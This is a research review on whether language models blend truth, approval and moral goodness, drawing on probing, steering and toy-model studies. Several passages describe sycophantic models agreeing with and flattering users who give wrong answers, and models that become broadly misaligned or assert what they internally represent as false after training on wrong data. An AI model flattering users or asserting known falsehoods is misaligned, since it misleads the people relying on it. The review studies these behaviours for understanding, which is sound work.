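# Positivity bias in human text and the mixing of truth, approval and goodness in language models

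## The question: truth, approval and goodness in text and in a language model

English uses "right" for facts, for agreement and for conduct. "The right answer" matches the facts, "that's right" accepts what somebody has just said, and "the right thing to do" is the decent or sensible course. Merriam-Webster's entry for *right* has one sense for what is "just, good, or proper" and another for "conforming to facts or truth", but the two are close. Its note on synonyms says that "right" emphasizes fact or truth more strongly than "correct" does, and illustrates this with "the right thing to do". Wierzbicka (2002), in *Right and wrong*, traces the word from "straight" to "good", with a link to "true" when it described what another person had said. Over the centuries the adjective became much more common relative to "true". The one-word reply "Right." once meant roughly "you are right; you speak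 well", but a listener today can use it merely to acknowledge a remark.

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast quantity of text in which words work like this. People also use more positive words than negative ones, a pattern researchers call positivity bias. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed that this pattern is a human universal, an idea they called the Pollyanna hypothesis. Writers may also tend to pair praise with affirmation and blame with denial, as in "yes, good idea" and "no, that's awful". If they do, truth, approval and goodness are confounded, meaning that they vary together so closely that a model learning only from text could mistake one for another. The question is whether language models make this mistake and represent all three as one mixed quantity.

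### Five quantities

| Quantity | Meaning | A sentence high on it and low on another |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a statement matches the facts, whatever anyone says or feels about it | "The killers in the 1994 Rwandan genocide murdered hundreds of thousands of people." (true, very low valence) |
| Assent | Accepting a claim, by saying "yes", "right" or "I agree" | "Yes, I agree, 18 − 12 is 5." (assent to a falsehood) |
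| Approval | Favouring a thing, act or proposal | "I'm all for bribing the inspector." (approval of a wrong) |
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word or text, from negative to positive | "Everyone on Earth woke up happy this morning." (pleasant, false) |
| Moral goodness | How right or virtuous people judge an act to be | "She nursed her brother through the plague until he died." (a good act, grim words) |

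The subtraction example comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that agree with their users too readily or flatter them. The user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. The reply agrees with the user and praises them, but the answer is wrong. If the user had believed the answer was 6, the same agreement would have been correct, so agreement alone doesn't indicate whether an answer is true.

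Valence and moral goodness are the hardest pair to separate, because descriptions of wrongdoing are usually unpleasant to read. But descriptions of virtue can be unpleasant too. One example of virtue in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) is a person who smuggles clean water into a war-torn city at the risk of being shot. The word "good" adds to the difficulty because it can describe a deed, a meal or a sentence. To check that people can distinguish these kinds of good, Cho and colleagues took 17 sentences about acts from vile to admirable, wrote each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors, and had people rate all 68 for morality and grammar from −10 to 10. "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" scored 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar. A fluent sentence about selling counterfeit cancer medication scored −8.14 for morality and 8.21 for grammar.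 The correlation between the two ratings across all 68 sentences was only 0.05.

People have less information to judge by when they rate single words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as "free–unfree". It leaves out the scale from "trustworthy" to "untrustworthy" because that scale was not distinct enough from the one from "true" to "untrue". The meanings overlap in ordinary English, where a "true friend" is a trustworthy one. Some of the mixing that one might attribute to a model is therefore already in the vocabulary.

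### What a model learns, and how researchers look inside it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights over an enormous body of text to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty, or loss, for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The formula doesn't include truth or goodness, so a model learns either one only as far as it helps to predict text.

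Tracking the tone of a text can help a language model a good deal in predicting the next word. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models short film reviews that ended in "Conclusion: This movie is". If the review contains "horrible" and "hated", the next word is far more likely to be "terrible" than "great", so a model that tracks the review's tone will have a lower loss than one that does not.

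The tracking takes place in the model's activations. A model computes in layers, one after another, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. One can treat such a list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the points for positive words lie to one side and those for negative words to the other, the line between the two groups is a direction, or axis, for sentiment. The simplest way to find it is to subtract one average from the other:

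*w* = (average activation over positive examples) − (average activation over negative examples)

Multiplying each number in a new activation by the matching number in *w* and adding the results gives the activation's position along the axis. Tigges and colleagues used this method and four others to find a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, an early model, and all five gave similar directions. They then added multiples of the direction to the activations while the model was continuing a glowing review. More negative multiples produced more negative continuations. Researchers call this steering, and it is stronger evidence than finding a direction alone because it shows that moving the activations along the axis changes what the model writes.

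A probe is a simple classifier or direction that researchers fit to a model's activations to read a property from them. To build a probe for truth, they collect statements they know to be true or false, record the activation at the end of each, and fit the weights that best separate the true from the false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(*w*·*h*), where *h* is the activation after subtracting the average, *w* is the "truth direction", and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but not whether the model uses it.

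Developers then train the model further on instructions, people's ratings of its answers and rewards. This stage, called post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Post-training could also add new associations. If raters prefer answers that are both correct and agreeable, training rewards the model for both at once, whatever the pretraining text was like.

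### Three meanings of "entangled"

The claim that truth and goodness are entangled can be about the corpus, the text on which a model trains. It then means that such qualities are correlated in that text. For example, true statements might be more pleasant than false ones on average, or approving sentences might more often be affirmative. Anyone can check this by labelling sentences and counting them, without using a model. Correlations of this general kind do exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that natural text confounds truth with style, topic and frequency, and they built an artificial language for their experiments partly to avoid this problem.

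It may instead be a claim that the model represents the two quantities along one direction, or two that overlap, and uses what they share for both kinds of judgment. A natural way to test this is to steer the model's activations along the direction for one quantity and see whether the other changes. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models along their direction for praise, the models praised more but their rate of agreement hardly changed. This suggests that praise and agreement can change separately in those models, even though they look similar in behaviour.

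The fault may instead lie in the measurement. A probe is contaminated when it detects something other than the property it is named for. Poulis and colleagues fitted truth probes to plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored the probes on a scale where 1 means that every true statement ranks above every false one, 0.5 is chance and 0 is the exact reverse. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. The signal at those layers therefore depended on polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). It plausibly recorded whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only in affirmative sentences. By the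 middle layers, a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence had become dominant.

Not every truth probe fails in this way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well wording alone, without a model's activations or any knowledge of the world, predicts the labels in commonly used sets of true and false statements. On most of them, the result is close to chance. In one comparison, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger were tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while wording alone scored 0.49. This is good evidence that the probes don't rely on vocabulary, but it doesn't rule out the error with Paris and Australia, because counting words can't show which country a city is in.

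Each of the three can hold without the others. The clearest case of correlation without shared machinery comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress a set of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. With twelve correlated features and fewer than six numbers, the networks arranged the features in a circle that mirrored the correlations, so related features shared directions. With twelve numbers, every feature got a direction at right angles to the rest, although the correlations in the data were the same. On Wikipedia text, related words clustered under heavy compression. The clustering weakened as space grew, and returned when training penalised large weights. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but they show that correlation in the data makes overlap efficient without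 making it inevitable.

A model could also develop shared machinery from a balanced corpus if post-training rewarded only answers that were both true and pleasing. Researchers can also introduce contamination themselves by choosing examples badly. A truth probe fitted to cheerful truths and gloomy falsehoods might detect valence even in a model that represents truth and valence separately. So a count of positive words is not evidence about activations, and a probe that confuses two properties does not establish that the model confuses them. Prieto and colleagues traced one pattern from text to network. They found that the correlations among the names of the months in Wikipedia text form a cycle, and that a network trained on that text arranged the months in a circle. No comparable study seems to exist yet for truth, approval and goodness in a language model.

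### What depends on the answer

If a language model uses one internal quantity for both truth and approval, correcting what it treats as true may also change what it favours, and making it more approving may make it less accurate about facts. If the quantities are separate, a developer can correct either one without changing the other.

Experiments on false training data give reason to take the first possibility seriously. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, after further training on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. But bad advice about a car can be dangerous as well as false, so the training data mixed falsity with harm. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues removed the harm by training Qwen3.6-27B, an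 open model, on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics solutions to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

A single scale for truth and goodness would make some such spillover likely, but the details fit another explanation at least as well. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false fact at a time. Misalignment was worst where a truth probe still ranked the true version well above the false one that the model now asserted. When they put the same falsehood inside a coherent story, the probe's readings moved further towards it, and the model ended up less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. The misalignment seems to come from asserting what the model still represents as false. This closely resembles lying, and a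 model could connect lying with other bad conduct even if it kept truth and goodness on entirely separate axes.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, hold that models place "what is good" and "what is true" on one axis, which they probably learn from the way text links truth, value and agreement. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that truth can become a separate signal, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and a model that tracks this predicts the next token better. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, treat overlap among such qualities as part of what words mean, a product of "their natural correlation in language and thought". These accounts are partly compatible, since a model could carry a separate truth signal in its middle layers and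 still pass every yes-or-no answer through a common axis.

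## The view that text teaches a model one mixed dimension

Lu and colleagues suggest that their shared axis for truth and goodness probably forms during pretraining, when a model picks up "statistical regularities that link truth, value, and agreement in human language". Later tuning may refine it. They call its origin an open question. They could not observe the axis forming because every model they examined had already been instruction-tuned.

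Cho and colleagues, who tested moral, grammatical and economic value but not truth, expect a mixture for a different reason. They expect the ambiguity of the word "good" to draw a model's representations of good deeds, sentences and objects together. This could happen even if writers described good deeds no more grammatically than bad ones, whereas Lu and colleagues' explanation requires the qualities themselves to occur together. Both explanations are conjectures from the discussion sections of papers that tested models but did not measure the training text. Cho and colleagues say only that they "suspect" pretraining and post-training both contribute.

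Neither paper sets the argument out in steps. As three premises and a conclusion, it would run roughly like this:

1. In human text, truth, assent, approval and goodness go together, so a sentence that is high on one tends to be high on the others.
2. Next-token prediction rewards a model for tracking anything that correlates with what comes next, and a quantity that correlates with several useful things is worth more than a quantity that correlates with one.
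3. A model has limited room in its activations, and it saves room by using one variable for quantities that usually agree.
4. The model therefore learns a blend of truth, approval and goodness, and uses the blend wherever a text calls for any of them.

Each step of this argument has some support. People say "yes" to claims they believe and also to plans they like. Tracking tone lowers a model's loss on film reviews. Ravfogel and colleagues found that tracking truth also lowers loss in text where true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A model must also express very different judgments in the same few words. "Yes" can answer a question about arithmetic or abortion, so a single scale from rejection to acceptance would be a convenient last step before either answer. Lu and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain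 converts different rewards into one neural code to compare them.

The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that truth and goodness are correlated in text, which does not follow from text being mostly true and mostly positive. The second is that the model gains more from using one variable for both than it loses in prediction by confusing them.

### A skew is not an association

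Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the statements in a corpus are true and 70% are positive in tone. Let T = 1 for a true statement and G = 1 for a positive one, with 0 otherwise. If truth and tone are independent, the share of statements that are both true and positive is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The covariance of T and G is the actual share minus the share expected under independence, so here it is 0. A corpus can therefore be heavily skewed toward both true and positive statements even when a statement's tone gives no information about its truth.

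Now suppose that 66% of the statements are both true and positive, with the totals unchanged.

| Statements out of 100 | No association | Weak association |
|---|---|---|
| True and positive | 63 | 66 |
| True and negative | 27 | 24 |
| False and positive | 7 | 4 |
| False and negative | 3 | 6 |

The covariance is now 0.66 − 0.63 = 0.03. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.03 / √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.22. Among true statements, 73% are positive, compared with 40% of false ones.

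Two sets of text can contain the same number of positive words and the same number of true statements but differ in how often positivity and truth occur together. Positivity bias, however large, therefore cannot establish the first premise, that the two are correlated in human text. A model can learn this bias by making positive words somewhat more likely everywhere, without linking them to truth. Evidence for the premise has to come from labelling the same sentences for both positivity and truth and counting the combinations.

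Unequal skews also limit how strongly truth and tone can correlate. If 90 of 100 statements are true and 70 are positive, at least 20 true statements must be negative, and the correlation cannot exceed about 0.51. A perfect correlation would be possible only if the two shares were equal.

### How a probe can look mixed when the model is not

The weak association in the right-hand column is enough to mislead a researcher about a model that keeps truth and tone perfectly separate. Let the activation for each statement be

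*h* = T·*u* + G·*v* + noise

where *u* and *v* are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The model adds *u* when the statement is true and *v* when it is positive, and neither affects the other. A researcher builds a truth probe from the difference of averages between true and false statements. The noise averages out. The truth term contributes exactly *u*. But the true statements are also more often positive, so some of *v* survives the subtraction:

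*w* = *u* + [P(G = 1 | T = 1) − P(G = 1 | T = 0)]·*v*

The bracket is the share of true statements that are positive minus the share of false statements that are positive. Here it is 0.73 − 0.40 = 0.33, so the probe points along *u* + 0.33*v*. Its cosine with *v* (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) is 0.33 / √(1 + 0.33²), or about 0.31. The probe's "truth direction" therefore points partly towards goodness, even though the model represents truth and goodness at right angles.

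Comparing two probes makes the problem worse. A tone probe built from the same statements is *v* + 0.14*u*, because 94% of positive statements are true, compared with 80% of negative ones. The cosine between the truth probe and the tone probe is about 0.45. If the model represents tone three times as strongly as truth in its activations, which is plausible because tone is evident from the words themselves, the truth probe points halfway between the truth and tone directions.

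The tilt disappears if the same share of true and false statements is positive, because the bracket is then zero and the probe is *u*. Using equal numbers of true and false statements is not enough, since 73% of one group and 40% of the other would still be positive. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), classifiers trained on equally sized groups of examples with and without a concept often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with it.

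Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied a version of this remedy to truth probes. They pooled plain statements about cities with negated ones so that the association between a city and its country would cancel out. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better to new topics. The remedy was less dependable for steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, they pushed false statements along a probe direction and measured how much this made the model label them true, with 0 for no effect and 1 for full success. Adding negated city statements to the probe's training data raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, a drop they could not explain.

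Some probes also correct for the tilt statistically. Marks and Tegmark give a formula that multiplies the difference between the group averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within each group. In the invented example, with a noise variance of 0.05 in every direction, the formula shrinks the unwanted part of the probe from 0.33 to about 0.07. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, finds the same direction under ideal conditions.

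*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier can mix two concepts even when a representation stores them separately. The proof applies to classifiers that place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. It assumes that the two concepts occupy entirely separate coordinates and that the target concept's coordinates are sufficient for 100% accuracy. The classifier will still use the other concept's coordinates if they also sort the examples nearest the boundary correctly, because tilting the boundary to use them widens the gap between it and those examples. This can happen with only a few such examples.

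The damage depends on the size of the correlation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 sentences from an artificial grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They then made chosen pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the data used to fit probes to two small models. Logistic-regression probes held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then degraded, so a correlation of 0.22 would probably do little harm to such a probe. A plain difference of averages has no such threshold, because its tilt grows in direct proportion to the bracket.

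Steering with a tilted probe doesn't solve the problem either. Adding *u* + 0.33*v* to an activation raises the reading for goodness by a third as much as the reading for truth, and a researcher who saw more praise in the output might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both. Erasing a direction carries the same risk. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judged people's profession without using gender, but began to depend on gender after an erasure with a tilted probe that was meant to remove it. Mueller and colleagues found another kind of spillover, in which steering one feature often changed several concepts even though the effects of different features hardly interacted. Spillover is therefore weaker evidence of a mixed quantity than it appears, unless the researcher has balanced the data used to find the steering direction and checked unrelated concepts.

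Even perfect readings of truth and goodness would correlate on ordinary text, at 0.22 in the example, because the qualities themselves do. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) argues that a model cannot encode correlated factors in statistically independent parts of its representation, and proposes conditional independence as the standard instead. Here, that means checking whether the truth reading still varies with tone among only true statements, or only false ones.

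Vennemeyer and colleagues varied whether the user's claim was correct independently of whether the reply contained praise. The directions they found for praise and agreement were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Flattering a user is a narrow kind of approval, so this result may not extend to moral goodness. Differences in tone also don't readily explain the overlap that Lu and colleagues report, since one of their tests used statements about alphabetical order, which are emotionally neutral.

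### What a model gains by merging

The contaminated probe shows only that apparent mixing can be false. Whether training would produce a mixture depends on the premise about limited room. The best evidence on that premise comes from small networks whose features researchers can control.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) examined networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. When there was room, the networks gave correlated features directions at right angles. With less room, they placed correlated features close together. They merged a correlated pair *a* and *b* into the single quantity (*a* + *b*)/√2, discarding the difference between them, only when there was not enough room for both. The third premise describes this last case.

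Even a model with room for only one dimension need not mix truth and tone equally. The formula gives them equal weights because the two toy features vary equally. In the invented corpus, truth has a variance of only 0.09 because nearly everything is true, while tone has a variance of 0.21. The single direction that preserves the most variance gives truth a weight of 0.23 and tone a weight of 0.97. If both qualities mattered equally for prediction, the model's one dimension would mostly represent sentiment and only slightly represent truth. This would be worse for accuracy than the balanced mixture suggested by the phrase "truth and goodness on one axis".

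Prieto and colleagues provide a better mechanism for the mixing view, because they show that overlap between features can help a network and is not just a drawback of limited space. Their network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better when related words, such as the band members' surnames, were also present, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. Evidence for one feature made up for weak evidence about another. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, so it is favoured by training that penalises large weights, as language-model training commonly does. If approval and truth are correlated in text, a language model could benefit in the same way, using signs of approval as evidence of truth when direct evidence is weak.

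Two directions can overlap and still represent separate quantities. In the network that arranged the months in a circle, no two months were at right angles, but a linear decoder recovered which months were present almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variance. The network also had a threshold that suppressed false alarms, so words associated with the Beatles did not by themselves trigger "Beatles". A model could similarly place truth and goodness at an angle of 70 degrees, benefit from the overlap, and still distinguish pleasant falsehoods from unpleasant facts.

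Larger generative models offer some support for real mixing. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models on data in which some factors were correlated, using methods meant to give each factor its own dimension. The correlated factors became entangled, although a few labels were enough to realign them afterwards. The methods may have caused part of this entanglement, because they favour statistically independent dimensions, and dimensions that each represented one correlated factor would themselves be correlated. Next-token prediction does not require dimensions to be independent.

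The mixture could also depend on the order in which a model learns distinctions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed how a table of which words follow which contexts shapes a model's representations. The dimensions that account for most of the pattern in the table emerge first in training. In a toy corpus about organisms, the first dimension separated plants from animals, and the next mainly separated mammals from other animals. By analogy, a language model might learn a broad contrast between favourable and unfavourable text before it learned to tell true from merely pleasant. The mixture would then be a stage of training, and it would persist only if training stopped too early or the finer distinction brought too little benefit.

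### Why prediction usually favours separation

A model trained to predict well loses information whenever it treats two imperfectly correlated qualities as one. In the right-hand column of the table, truth and tone do not match in 28 of 100 statements. Knowing a statement's tone removes only about 7% of the uncertainty, in bits, about whether it is true. A model that kept only tone would therefore have very little information for predicting anything that depends on truth.

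The learning theory that Cho and colleagues cite supports this reply as much as it supports their conjecture. They appeal to "predictive differentiation and redundancy compression", two principles from Gluck and Myers (1993). Compression draws together redundant signals, and differentiation pushes apart signals that predict different things. Which effect is stronger for truth and goodness depends on how often the two lead to different continuations in text, which the principles don't specify.

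Recent experiments suggest that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, tend to represent different factors separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained them on artificial sequences produced by several hidden factors and controlled how strongly the factors depended on one another. The networks quickly learned to represent the factors separately, even though this discarded information about how they were linked. When the dependence was small, the factors stayed separate throughout training at some loss of accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from the premise about economy. The dependence in these sequences is not the same measure as the correlation of 0.22 above, so the result doesn't show whether truth and tone are linked weakly enough to stay separate.

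The number of different predictions a model learns to make also matters. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) trained networks on several tasks that depended on the same hidden quantities. In transformers, the directions for those quantities were at right angles once there were at least as many tasks as quantities. Predicting ordinary text involves a wide variety of tasks. Some continuations, such as a correction or the next line of a calculation, depend on whether a statement is true, and others, such as a compliment, depend on how people feel about it. That variety should favour separate directions. A theoretical argument in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also supports this. It assumes that hidden concepts generate text and derives a direct link between the representations learned through next-token prediction and the probabilities of those concepts given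 the text.

Language models have separated truth from probability, which can correlate with truth far more strongly than tone does in the example. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95 for Spanish–English translations and −0.89 for negated translations. A model that treated probable statements as true would be right about the plain sentences and wrong about the negated ones. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated, while truth probes from the larger models generally transferred well. Negation provides many counterexamples, so truth is probably easier to separate from probability than from approval.

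Training could leave the two merged if counterexamples are too rare. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples in which they diverge are enough. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis, the table records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often, so an exceptional continuation eventually counts as much as a common one. That result assumes very long training and at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Large language models have far fewer dimensions, and an exception that appears once in a billion words may leave no trace in them.

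Separation may also improve prediction too little for training to produce it. In another example with invented numbers, "Actually" follows 5% of false statements and 1% of true ones, and 90% of statements are true. A model that tracks truth perfectly then has about 0.005 bits less loss at that position than one that ignores it. Over trillions of tokens, small reductions in loss can shape a network, but truth competes for limited capacity with every other feature that reduces loss more. In much promotional or fictional writing, the next sentence would be the same whether or not the last one was accurate.

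Truth takes more work to compute than tone. The word "horrible" is negative on its own, but to check a claim about a city, the model must retrieve a fact and compare it with the sentence. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for agreeing with a correct user was almost identical to the one for agreeing with a mistaken user, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Poulis and colleagues also found that polarity outweighed truth in the early layers they probed. At layer 7, polarity accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and truth for 10%. A small network, or the early part of a large one, may have only the signal that is easier to compute.

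A model may not have learned whether a claim is true. If it had to estimate this from tone alone in the invented corpus, its best estimates would be 94% for a positive statement and 80% for a negative one. This inference is sound because the correlation is real, and a model could make it while having entirely separate directions for truth and goodness. If a model's estimates of truth rise with pleasantness for obscure claims but not for familiar ones, ignorance explains the pattern at least as well as a mixed dimension does. To support the mixing view, the effect must persist for facts that the model demonstrably knows.

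## The view that truth is learned as a signal of its own

A model could learn to tell true statements from false ones without relying on tone. Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second, however pleasant or unpleasant either claim is.

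### A language of four-token texts

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether this incentive is enough by inventing a language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An English equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. For each text, the generator draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T = 1, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are drawn at random from all N attributes. The language has no praise, blame, style or topic, so only shared truth or falsity links the two halves of a text.

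Suppose a model has memorized every correct attribute and must predict the last token. If it ignores T, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over the list. If it knows T, it can be certain in true texts and spread its bets only in false ones. For a long list, the losses are:

| Text | Loss when the model ignores T | Loss when the model knows T |
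|---|---|---|
| True (probability ρ) | −log ρ | 0 |
| False (probability 1 − ρ) | log N − log(1 − ρ) | log N |

Weighting each row by its probability and subtracting gives the average saving from knowing T:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the amount of uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. T is not an input to the model, but the first half of the text reveals it. If the first attribute is correct, T is almost certainly 1, because a random pick would be correct only once in N times.

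In this language, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in the training data. A model that learned truth this way from text that mostly repeated a misconception would treat the misconception as true.

### How a small network computes the signal

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this language, with 512 subjects and 99% of texts true. Learning had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the networks memorized the correct attributes, but they predicted them just as confidently after a false first half, even though those predictions were usually wrong. A linear classifier could not tell true texts from false ones by the networks' activations until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the networks became less confident after a false first half.

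The truth signal took longer to appear when false texts were rarer, but it still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false. With no false texts, networks with trainable attention ignored the first half and formed no truth signal.

The mechanism depends on vectors cancelling each other. In a simplified version of the network, "France" adds a vector that points towards "Paris" and away from "France", while "Paris" adds one that points towards "France" and away from "Paris". These largely cancel in a true text such as "France, Paris", so the activation is shorter than in "France, Rome", where the vectors don't cancel.

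A linear probe can't detect this difference in length directly. The true pairs "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" contain the same four words as the false pairs "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so the activations of the two sets have the same total. A linear score therefore can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

The next step, layer normalization, rescales every activation to a standard length. Each activation also has a component that marks the position in the text and is the same for true and false texts. Rescaling makes this component larger in short activations than in long ones. If the component starts at 1 and the activation has length 1.5 in the true text and 2 in the false one, it becomes 0.67 and 0.5, and a threshold between these values separates the two texts. Rescaling also amplifies the network's prediction of the second attribute in true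 texts, which makes the network more confident where its prediction is more likely to be correct.

### The same signal in pretrained models

The two phases also appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained somewhat larger transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. But they made the pairs themselves, matching true sentences with true ones and false with false, so they assumed the hypothesis and didn't test whether it holds for ordinary text.

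Ravfogel and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, come closer. The model's probability for the correct last word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones. The researchers then steered the model from its average activation for false sentences towards its average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. The result fits a model that has learned that false statements appear together, but it also fits one that has learned the more general rule that texts continue as they began.

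Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, show the signal developing during pretraining. At step 1,000, the model completed fewer than 1% of the test facts correctly, and a probe could not distinguish true preceding sentences from false ones. By the last checkpoint, the model completed 88% correctly, and the probe scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The phases overlapped more than in the small networks, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalization created this separation. The signal emerged gradually over many layers. Their small network shows that a truth signal can arise without evaluation, but large models probably compute theirs differently.

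### The corpus check counts denials

Part of the hypothesis is that false assertions cluster in text, and Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that they do, based on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators labelled whether each mentioned event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels expressed certainty, from 2,913 documents, and found that 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered independently, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between documents than expected by chance.

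The labels don't support that conclusion. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who describe the dataset in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event "based solely on the provided text", without outside knowledge. The label that Ravfogel and colleagues call certain-false marks an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen. In one example, a driver brakes and reverses the engine "but was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets this label, although the sentence may be accurate. Words such as "did not", "prevent" and "can not" usually signal such an event.

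The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but they measure polarity and do not measure whether the documents are accurate. The annotation rules may have produced some of the clustering. Li and colleagues told their annotators that when a text rules out an event, the same label applies to the event's preconditions, which an earlier dataset covering the same documents had recorded.

The documents are also a poor source of falsehoods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Nearly a third are about military conflicts, and hurricanes are the next most common topic. Such text probably contains many more accurate denials than false claims.

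Even if the labels did record false assertions, the association would be weak. If one mention is labeled certain-false, the chance that another in the same document has the same label rises from about 2% to about 4%. One label carries about 0.0003 bits of information about another, compared with about 0.15 bits in the four-token language at the same rate of falsehood. A long document provides many such clues, so together they could still matter. A proper test of the hypothesis would check assertions against the facts and then count how often false ones share a document or an author.

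### Reliable and unreliable sources

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give an older explanation, based on the people and organizations that write the text. No source is right about everything, they point out, so a model can't learn a general notion of truth by copying one. But reliable sources may resemble each other, for example in their formality or the facts they agree on. A model could group them into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether that persona is writing, and continue the text accordingly.

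Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that read the model's activations after the question predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The model had not yet written an answer, so the prediction can't have come from checking the answer against the facts. The researchers suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

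Further training on truthful answers to some questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. However, as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score higher just by contradicting the question more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. These results are therefore stronger evidence that a habit of falsehood spreads between topics than that a habit of truth does.

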